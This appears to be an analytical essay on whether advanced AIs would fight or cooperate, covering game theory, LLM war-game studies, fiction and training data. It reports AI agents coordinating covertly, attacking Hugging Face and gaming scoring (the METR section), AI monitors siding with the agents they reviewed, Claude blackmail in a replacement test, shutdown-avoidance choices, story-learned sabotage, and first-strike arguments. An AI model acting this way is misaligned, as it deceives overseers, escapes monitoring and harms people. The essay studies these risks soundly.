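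This is the main reason to expect conflict. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one of them develops superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes that the United States would find it hard to reassure its rivals that it would not abuse a decisive advantage if they were confident that it would gain one and use it against them, but that promises could help a lot if they were unsure. Similarly, in the example, if the weaker side sees a 60% chance that the 60:40 split will last and otherwise expects to get 0.2, waiting is worth 0.32 to it, slightly more than the 0.3 it expects from war.

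Copying AIs makes a surprise attack less attractive, because a system with hidden backups is hard to destroy. But it could also reduce the losses from war, since an AI that can restore itself from a backup loses less in a fight than a country that loses a city. When both sides have less to lose by fighting, there are fewer deals that both would prefer to war.

Strong AIs would be more likely to keep the peace if they could read each other's code, since this could expose bluffs and make promises easier to check. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. Two players who would betray each other in the ordinary game can cooperate in this one if each submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Neither player gains by switching to a different program, because the other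 player's program would then betray them. This fails if the two programs differ by even a comma, but later researchers designed programs that cooperate whenever they can prove that the other will.

A trained AI model is much harder to understand than these short programs. *Freeing Thucydides* grants that people can't tell how a model will behave by inspecting its internal numbers alone. Each side also has to know that the model it inspects is the one its rival uses. Wolpert proved that perfect prediction is impossible for at least one of two independent machines, but a deal doesn't need it. Suppose the two sides agree on a 60:40 split, and a side that gets cheated ends up with nothing. The weaker side still prefers the deal to war if the risk of being cheated is below 25%, and the stronger side does if the risk is below about 17%.

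AIs might also merge their aims, which people can't do. Two rivals could train a joint successor that gives 60% weight to one side's goals and 40% to the other's, and then hand over their weapons and computers to it. This solves the commitment problem because no rising side is left to break its promise, but either party might secretly sabotage the successor during training. Joint control is a less drastic option. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, recommends research on principles for sharing control of powerful systems. It also suggests studying AI mediators that propose contracts to two people, and notes that a mediator may have to choose between a fair proposal and one that both will accept.

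*Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small agreements of this kind will grow into comprehensive ones, possibly very quickly by human standards. The essay is openly speculative, and one reader objected that higher stakes could lead to war, because actors might find the risk of losing intolerable. Someone must also have the authority to make the deal. If the AIs serve governments, political leaders have to trust them with weapons. The essay argues that leaders will already be relying on AIs to run their armies and economies by then. This is plausible, but it would mean that leaders had already given up much of their control.

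These solutions may work less well between AIs and people. *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025) uses the same bargaining model and argues that misjudgements and commitment problems are especially likely there, partly because people struggle to measure what AIs can do. AIs might understand each other better than people understand them.

### The case for striking first

A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, A. Nobody, argues that war between AIs is close to certain. The argument has four steps:

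1. An AI with almost any goal is safer without rivals, so it has a reason to destroy them.
2. It could do so in a single attack, perhaps within seconds, once it had access to all of a rival's backups.
3. Cooperation is unstable, because a single AI that attacks others would force all the rest to attack first.
4. People would mistake the attacks for ordinary technical failures.

The motive in step 1 is plausible, but an AI would have to weigh it against the risk of attacking. A state would also be safer without rivals, but most states don't try to destroy theirs.

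Step 2 is hard for the attacker. Suppose a target has twenty hidden backups and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding them all is only 36%, and a failed attack leaves behind a rival that now knows it has an enemy. A. Nobody accepts that permanent destruction is hard to guarantee and says the winner might have to suppress surviving copies for a long time, so the war might not be instant.

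Step 3 doesn't follow, because one aggressor gives the others a reason to defend themselves and to unite against it, but not to attack each other. A. Nobody's comparison to the spread of nuclear weapons is a poor one, because nine states have them and none has launched a nuclear attack on another to avoid being attacked first. A. Nobody also says that somebody will build an AI to hunt other AIs, and that it must be the most advanced of all because it would otherwise fail. But it might not be the most advanced, and it might fail.

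Step 4 makes the theory hard to test, because if a secret war looks just like ordinary technical failures, such failures are not evidence of a war.

There is nevertheless a precise condition under which A. Nobody would be right. Suppose that attacking first adds f to either side's chance of winning. The two sides' expectations from attacking first add up to 1 + 2f − c_A − c_B, so no split can satisfy both if

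2f > c_A + c_B

With costs of 0.1 each, peace is in danger if surprise adds more than 10 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning. If it adds 15, the stronger side expects 0.65 from attacking and the weaker side 0.45. These total 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide, so no split gives both sides as much as they expect from attacking. Two AIs could then end up at war even though both would prefer a peace they could rely on. Hidden backups, secure data centres and slow, visible weapons all reduce the advantage of surprise. Game theory alone can't show whether surprise attacks between AIs would be that effective, because that depends on computer security and military technology.

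### Language models in simulated crises

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested four current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 320 short games about conflict. In each period, every agent chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The instructions ranked attacking a peaceful opponent as the best outcome, followed by peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

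| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two agents that can send messages, unknown length | 42.5% |
| Two agents that know there are ten periods | 100% |

Non-binding messages made war less common. Adding a third agent made it more common, but most of the increase may come from having one more agent that could attack. If agents attacked independently and as often as in the two-agent games, three of them would start a war in about 79% of games. A high rate of war is also unsurprising because the game lacked the things that make peace attractive in Fearon's account. The agents could not divide anything, and nobody could punish an attacker afterward because the game was over.

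*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a richer simulation, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Both sides made nuclear threats or took other nuclear steps in 95% of games. After such a step, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war was rare, and a model chose it deliberately only once.

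GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of its eight games with one, because it became much more willing to escalate when time was running out. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. The result still suggests that a model may seem cautious in one test but not be cautious in another.

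The commitment problem appeared in every game about a rising and a declining power, where models reasoned that they had to act before the balance shifted. But according to one model's explanation, the scenario described the opportunity as one that might not come again. The games therefore show that models can follow this logic when a scenario suggests it, but not that they would reach it unprompted.

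Other studies confirm that models' choices depend heavily on how the scenario is set up. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, in which eight models chose escalating actions 10.7% of the time in the ordinary version and 28.6% when the scenario emphasised coercion. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which models changed their decisions when researchers reworded a crisis or simply ran it again.

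A short instruction can also make models more peaceful. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had one small model play eight countries over fourteen simulated days. When they told it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. They ran each version only ten times, and the model was much weaker than today's best, so the exact figure may not hold more generally. But if fewer than fifty extra words can change the result this much, a high rate of escalation in a simulation depends as much on the instructions as on the model.

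In all these experiments, the AIs played countries or abstract opponents whose aims the researchers supplied. The results are most relevant to governments that might take advice from AI in a crisis, and are much weaker evidence about how AIs would behave if they had aims of their own and something real to lose.

### Could good AIs hold bad ones in check?

A more hopeful view is that having many AIs is itself a protection. OpenAI wrote in its founding announcement in December 2015 that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and as widely distributed as possible. In an interview that month, Sam Altman compared the future to a society in which most people are good and together contain the few who aren't. He thought it far more likely that many AIs would stop occasional bad actors than that one AI would become a billion times more powerful than everything else. Elon Musk, another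 founder, argued that giving AI to as many people as possible was the best defence against its misuse. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, similarly said in 2024 that smarter, good AIs would take down badly behaved ones, as police forces and armies do with people.

Good AIs could restrain bad ones if the good ones have more resources, if defence isn't much harder than attack, and if they really oppose the bad ones. The first condition is plausible where most chips belong to companies and governments that want order, but the other two are more doubtful.

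An attacker may need to find only one weakness, while a defender has to protect everything. In biology, a new disease could spread around the world before anyone had made enough vaccine, even if an AI designed the vaccine in a day. In computer security the balance is less clear, because both sides can use a program that finds flaws, and defenders can run it on their software before releasing it.

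Automated contests give some evidence of how strong AIs might interact. In 2016, the US military research agency DARPA held its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines competed without human help. Each had to find flaws in the same software, repair its own copy and attack its rivals' copies. A machine lost points if its repair slowed a program down or broke it. The winner, Mayhem, then played against human teams in a separate contest and finished last.

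DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, tested only defence. The finalists' systems, which used language models, found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43. They also found 18 unplanted flaws and supplied repairs for 11. Finding flaws was easier than fixing them, which favours attackers, and the gap may be larger in practice because owners can take weeks to install a repair. But these systems ran on models far weaker than those of late 2026, and the contest shows that automated defence can work. Neither contest included a strong AI trying to seize power, so they don't show who would win such a fight.

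The other doubt is whether AIs set to guard against each other would do so. They might have more in common with each other than with the people who gave them the job.

### The agents that joined forces

Some evidence on this comes from a July 2026 security test in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

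Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. METR thinks the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. In their recorded reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, and they showed a general inclination to help their "peers".

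The agents' inclination to cooperate went beyond narrow self-interest. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of the work on. The cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

The incident shows cooperation among copies. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. They had little to fight over, because a trick that fooled the scoring system would have helped all of them. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of their behaviour. The incident doesn't show what AIs from competing companies would do if only one of them could win.

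Copies of the same model don't always cooperate either. In Payne's simulation, each model also played one game against itself. The two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were using nuclear weapons by turn 4, and one had defeated the other by turn 7. They had opposing roles, while the agents in OpenAI's test had a common problem. An AI's goals may therefore be a better predictor of whether it cooperates than which model it is.

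METR's investigation illustrates how hard it is to use AIs as guards. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were examining. In one case, an analysis didn't make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents had approved the action. METR found no specific case of its AI analysts lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

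This is a serious problem for the idea that good AIs will catch bad ones, though it suggests poor judgement more than disloyalty. A developer could reduce the risk by using a monitor from another company, trained differently and rewarded for finding misconduct. Nobody knows how well this would work with much stronger systems, which might find it worthwhile to strike a deal with the monitor.

### Harm without a war

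*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and many colleagues, lists conflict as one of three ways groups of AIs can fail. They can also fail to coordinate when they want the same thing, as when two delivery robots block a doorway because each keeps giving way to the other. Or they can collude, cooperating in ways that harm everyone else.

Programs can collude without making a secret agreement. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published experiments in which simple pricing programs competed for customers. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. When one cut its price, the others made undercutting unprofitable by cutting theirs too, then gradually raised prices again. More capable AIs could collude in the same way to set wages or to keep quiet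 about each other's misconduct.

Competition can also do damage when the AIs aren't hostile to each other, because developers who fear losing a race have a reason to spend less time on safety. In a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger in this model can increase when teams know more about each other's progress, since a team that knows it is slightly behind may cut corners to catch up. Inspection therefore helps when it lets rivals check that everyone is keeping a promise, but it can make things worse when it only shows them who is ahead.

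Systems that each follow a sensible rule can also produce a result that nobody wanted. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same biology book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost more than $23 million. The mistake was harmless because nobody had to buy the book and a person could easily reset the price.

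In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how something similar could happen to the whole economy. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, companies gradually hand over their management to AI because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade mainly with each other and grow so fast that people can no longer follow what they do. Together they use up resources that people need to survive, even though each company serves its customers and no AI rebels or starts a war. Any company that tries to slow down loses business to the others. Critch assumes that governments fail to intervene while they still can, and he offers the scenario as a story rather than a forecast.

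*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, suggests that general ability might first appear in a network of specialised agents that pass work to each other, even if no single agent has it. This would be hard to prevent by testing one model at a time. The paper proposes keeping such agents in controlled markets, with records that people can audit and reputations that the agents can lose.

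Peace among AIs could be bad for people too. In Fearon's model, a side's share of a settlement depends on how well it would do in a war. Suppose a group of AIs with their own aims had a 95% chance of defeating humanity, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what was at stake by fighting. People could then expect 5% − 10% = −5% from a war, so they would do better to accept any share, however small. The AIs might still leave people a generous share, but only if the AIs cared about them or had bound themselves to do so earlier, while people still had the power to refuse.

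## How far the picture of warring machines comes from fiction

Most films about war with machines show the machines fighting people, rather than several strong AIs contesting the world among themselves. Yet these films have made war with machines so familiar that some people dismiss any forecast of fighting AIs as science fiction.

### Whom the machines fight

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity. Shortly before the rebellion reaches the robot factory, its director plans to build different robots in each country, with different languages, so that they will hate each other and never unite against people. His reasoning is that people are safer with several rival machines than with one, but he is too late to carry out the plan.

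In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), an American defence computer discovers that the Soviet Union has one too. The two machines start exchanging information, and when their governments cut the link, they use nuclear missiles to force them to restore it. The machines then join forces and take over the world. In *The Terminator* (1984), a single defence system, Skynet, starts a nuclear war and fights the human survivors. The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) is closer to the contest scenario, since two surveillance AIs of comparable ability, the Machine and Samaritan, work against each other.

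| Work | Who opposes whom | Closest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Many robots against people | Neither |
| *Colossus* | Two AIs, soon united, against governments | A single AI in control |
| *The Terminator* | One AI against people | A single AI in control |
| *Person of Interest* | Two AIs, each with human helpers | Several strong AIs |

The four works show that fiction doesn't favour the contest scenario in particular, though they were picked for their differences and can't show how common each plot is. Stories about a single all-knowing mind are also old. Medieval scholars such as Roger Bacon were rumoured to own a bronze head that could answer any question, according to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, and those stories end badly too. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, calls artificial superintelligence a staple of science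 fiction and gives HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as the best-known case. In most of Vernor Vinge's stories, as Noahpinion describes them, AI becomes godlike almost instantly once it passes a threshold. Anyone who rejects the contest scenario because it sounds like a film has at least as much reason to reject the single godlike AI.

### What a plot needs

The Royal Society's report gives several reasons why stories about AI resemble each other. Film and television need bodies, so the machines usually look like people and human actors play them. Conflict holds an audience's attention, and a perfect world makes a dull story. Studios also prefer to fund films that resemble earlier successes, which helps explain why the *Terminator* series was still going more than thirty years after it began.

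Suspense also requires that the heroes be able to lose but have some chance of winning. A small advantage repeated often enough usually destroys that balance, so a scriptwriter has to keep giving the weaker side lucky escapes. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. He thought this might be much more probable than human heroes driving off an army of robots, but that it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

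A real contest between AIs might also be almost impossible to film, because it could consist of stolen passwords, altered records and large purchases of chips. *Person of Interest* gets around this by having people do most of the visible fighting and having its two AIs negotiate through human spokespeople.

Unlike these plots, the theory of conflict usually predicts a deal, because war is destructive. Where it predicts war because a surprise attack gives an advantage, the war might well be short and one-sided. Fiction therefore probably exaggerates how long, visible and evenly matched a war between AIs would be. That isn't evidence that such a war is unlikely, since the reasons for fighting don't depend on how fiction portrays war.

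### Novelists and researchers

The people who developed the theory of the singularity were open about their debt to science fiction. Good (1966) found it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom raised the problem of keeping an ultraintelligent machine under control, and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He then took an objection from a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and answered that the machine could improve itself gradually instead. According to his obituaries, he later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, so ideas also moved from research into film.

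Vinge, who was both a novelist and a forecaster, suggested in his 1993 essay that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel the effects of the coming change, because they found it harder and harder to imagine a believable far future. Novelists have trouble writing characters much cleverer than themselves, and Vinge took this as a sign that nobody could foresee what minds much cleverer than our own would do. The essay also mentions stories in which the law forbids thinking machines. Vinge argued that real bans would fail, because each advance brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. That argument is about competition between states and companies, and it doesn't depend on the stories.

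Scientists have also used films to get attention. In 2014, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a warning about AI in *The Independent*, under a headline about the new film *Transcendence*.

These links make it easy to count the same opinion twice. If a novel and an essay by Vinge both describe an intelligence explosion, they give the reader one person's opinion. The same is true to a lesser degree when a researcher and a screenwriter who grew up with the same books agree.

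### Do the stories change what people believe?

The Royal Society's report, published in December 2018 with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, concludes that portrayals of AI in the English-speaking West concentrate on machines with human bodies and on extreme hopes and fears. It warns that this can mislead the public and lead to bad regulation. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, helped write the report, which draws on four workshops held between May 2017 and May 2018 with more than 150 experts from universities, journalism, politics and business. One analysis presented there covered more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

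This is good evidence about what the stories contain, but the claims about their effects rest mainly on expert judgement and comparisons with nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. Some participants thought frightening stories about nuclear power had been useful because they helped make engineers take safety seriously.

Surveys confirm that many people encounter AI through fiction. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites one survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. It also cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes a study whose participants mostly described watching science-fiction films when asked what they thought of AI.

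Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal measured these hopes and fears in *Scary Robots* (2019), a survey of more than a thousand people chosen to represent the British population. Asked what AI was, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% thought it meant robots. The respondents judged eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, about AI making life easier and AI extending life, caused more excitement than concern. The fearful stories included machines rising up against people, but none was about strong AIs fighting each other, so the survey doesn't show how many people expect that.

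None of these figures shows that films cause the fear. People who already worry about AI may choose to watch films about it, and people may worry for reasons unrelated to films, such as their jobs. Newspaper coverage doesn't easily explain the fear either, since a study of *The New York Times* found that its coverage of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic.

Even if AI films do make people more worried about AI, they might explain only a small part of public concern. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of people who have seen an AI film are worried, compared with 50% of those who haven't. Since 81% of the public has seen one, 58% of everyone would be worried. If films caused the whole difference, 50% would still be worried without them. The same calculation works for any measured gap.

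In a 2018 survey experiment on "killer robots" by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, people who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This part of the result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the films changed their opinions. Comparing countries doesn't solve this problem. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) notes that Japanese fiction more often shows robots as friends or tools, like the cartoon cat Doraemon. But Japan differs from Britain in many other ways that could affect opinion.

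A better method is to ask people for their views, give randomly chosen groups different material, and ask again. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes such an experiment. Participants read articles about AI, and one group's articles emphasised severe risks to society, to check whether a single reading session can shift opinions at all. To measure the influence of fiction, researchers could replace the articles with a film. They would also need to repeat the questions some weeks later, because an effect that fades overnight would matter little.

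### Fiction as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against arguing from films in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people replied with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* more than half the time. They didn't believe the films, but they treated them as historical cases, asking whether AI hadn't "led to" nuclear war before.

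Yudkowsky's main objection is that a story leaves out uncertainty. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%, while a novelist has to choose one and fill in all the details. Each detail makes the story less probable, yet the story feels like a single idea to accept or reject. Yudkowsky measures the evidence needed to single out a scenario in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If a scenario is so detailed that it takes 100 bits to single out, the first 98 only narrow the possibilities to four. Somebody who begins by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped the search for nearly all of that evidence. The question also draws attention to armies and who will win, and away from the many kinds of AI that people might build.

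The habit of treating fiction as evidence is hard to avoid. When someone cited a character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as evidence about brain implants, Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional person.

The opposite mistake is to treat a claim as false because films have made it familiar. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, covers both mistakes:

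odds after = odds before × P(film exists, if the claim is true) / P(film exists, if the claim is false)

If studios are just as likely to make films about robot wars whether or not such wars are likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a film is not evidence for or against them. Someone who gave the claim a 10% chance before seeing the film should still give it 10% afterwards. A careful author's forecast can count as a little evidence, but the author's reasons are better evidence than the plot.

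H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, *The World Set Free*. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. A politician who dismissed Szilard's warnings because the idea had appeared in a novel would have been wrong about the bomb. But most inventions in novels never appear, so this example doesn't make fiction a good guide.

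Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI wanting to survive, seizing resources and manipulating people reveal more about us than about language models. This may well be true of the tales, but people can only find out whether AI systems do these things by studying the systems.

A practical way to avoid both mistakes is to set the story aside and ask which of its premises still have support. The table does this for the usual picture of warring machines.

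| Premise | Support that remains without the stories |
|---|---|
| The machine wakes up and becomes conscious | Little, and the danger doesn't depend on it |
| The machine hates people | Little |
| The machine resists being switched off | An AI can rarely achieve its goal once it is off; models have resisted in tests |
| Several AIs have similar strength | Public scores since 2024, which leave out unreleased models |
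| Rivals fight although both would gain from a deal | Bargaining theory, if power shifts fast or surprise pays |
| Robot armies fight a long, even battle | Almost none |

The third row is less independent of fiction than it looks, because the models in those tests had themselves trained on stories about AI.

### Stories in the training data

Language models learn from huge collections of text, including some fiction. Meta reported that books of every kind made up 4.5% of the training mixture for its first LLaMA model, and web pages more than four fifths. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) therefore overstates the share of fiction, at least for that model, when it reports a "massive preponderance" of fiction in the data behind open models such as LLaMA. But even a small share of so much text contains a great many stories about AI.

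In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such material affects behaviour. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and varied only the training text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including science-fiction characters such as HAL 9000. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

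They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of which was "misaligned", such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, a model designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers or to the model's own values, which is close to the problem in the story Good discussed. The scenarios were divided into two sets, and the artificial documents covered the situations in only one of them.

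| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to new situations, while the bad examples had a small effect that didn't. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so even 51% doesn't show a strong preference for misconduct. After all four models had the same further training in good behaviour, the one with the extra bad examples chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Perhaps bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned clearly what it looks like.

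The drop from 45% to 31% is the best evidence that existing text about AI does some harm, but it can't be attributed to fiction. The filter flagged about 9% of the main training documents, including news and research as well as novels. Each version was also trained only once, and choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world.

Anthropic has linked fictional portrayals of AI to blackmail by its Claude models in a test. In the test, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided it completely in this test. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes the company as believing that the behaviour originally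 came from internet text that shows AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Teaching Claude Why*, the research behind this. They suggest that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would, a role they think it "most likely" learned from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that safety training had linked good behaviour to the name Claude.

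They also trained models on new stories about AIs that behave admirably. A large set of these stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. But this doesn't show that fiction about hostile AIs caused the blackmail. In another experiment, a small set of conversations in which the AI advised people on their own ethical problems, with no heroic machines in them, cut the average rate of misconduct in three tests from 22% to almost zero. Neither group ran the experiment needed to show that hostile-AI fiction was responsible, which would be to train two otherwise identical models, removing only that fiction from one model's training data and leaving in the news and safety research.

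Models can learn behaviour from fictional characters, even human ones. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one person asks another for advice. In some, the adviser is helpful while the conversation is polite but later sabotages the other person. The trained model behaved the same way with users, in situations the stories hadn't covered, and never sabotaged anyone who stayed polite.

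Blackmail by an AI does the same damage even if the model learned it from frightening fiction. Ed Finn, who writes about imagination and technology, worries about the thousands of frightening AI stories in training data. He wants to improve what he calls the machines' "imagination diet" (*Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, 2026). The evidence for that remedy is mixed. Good stories worked for Anthropic, but the fiction Tice and colleagues tried, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, did much worse than plain documents about how AIs should act in dangerous situations. The researchers suggest that novels spend too many words on scenery and plot, or that their small models couldn't apply lessons from everyday scenes to extreme ones.

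All of this research concerns how an AI treats people, and it is harder to say whether stories also make AIs more likely to fight each other. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) argues that models absorb the shape of stories, including conflicts that build towards a climax. That might partly explain why models escalated so readily in simulated nuclear crises, which read much like the start of a thriller. However, the same paper cites a study in which models played kind characters well and failed at morally ambiguous ones, so models don't simply learn from stories to act like villains. The crisis experiments used finished commercial models, so they can't separate the effect of stories from the rest of the training. Tice and colleagues have released their four models, so researchers could run the same simulations with them, though models that small may be too weak to play well.
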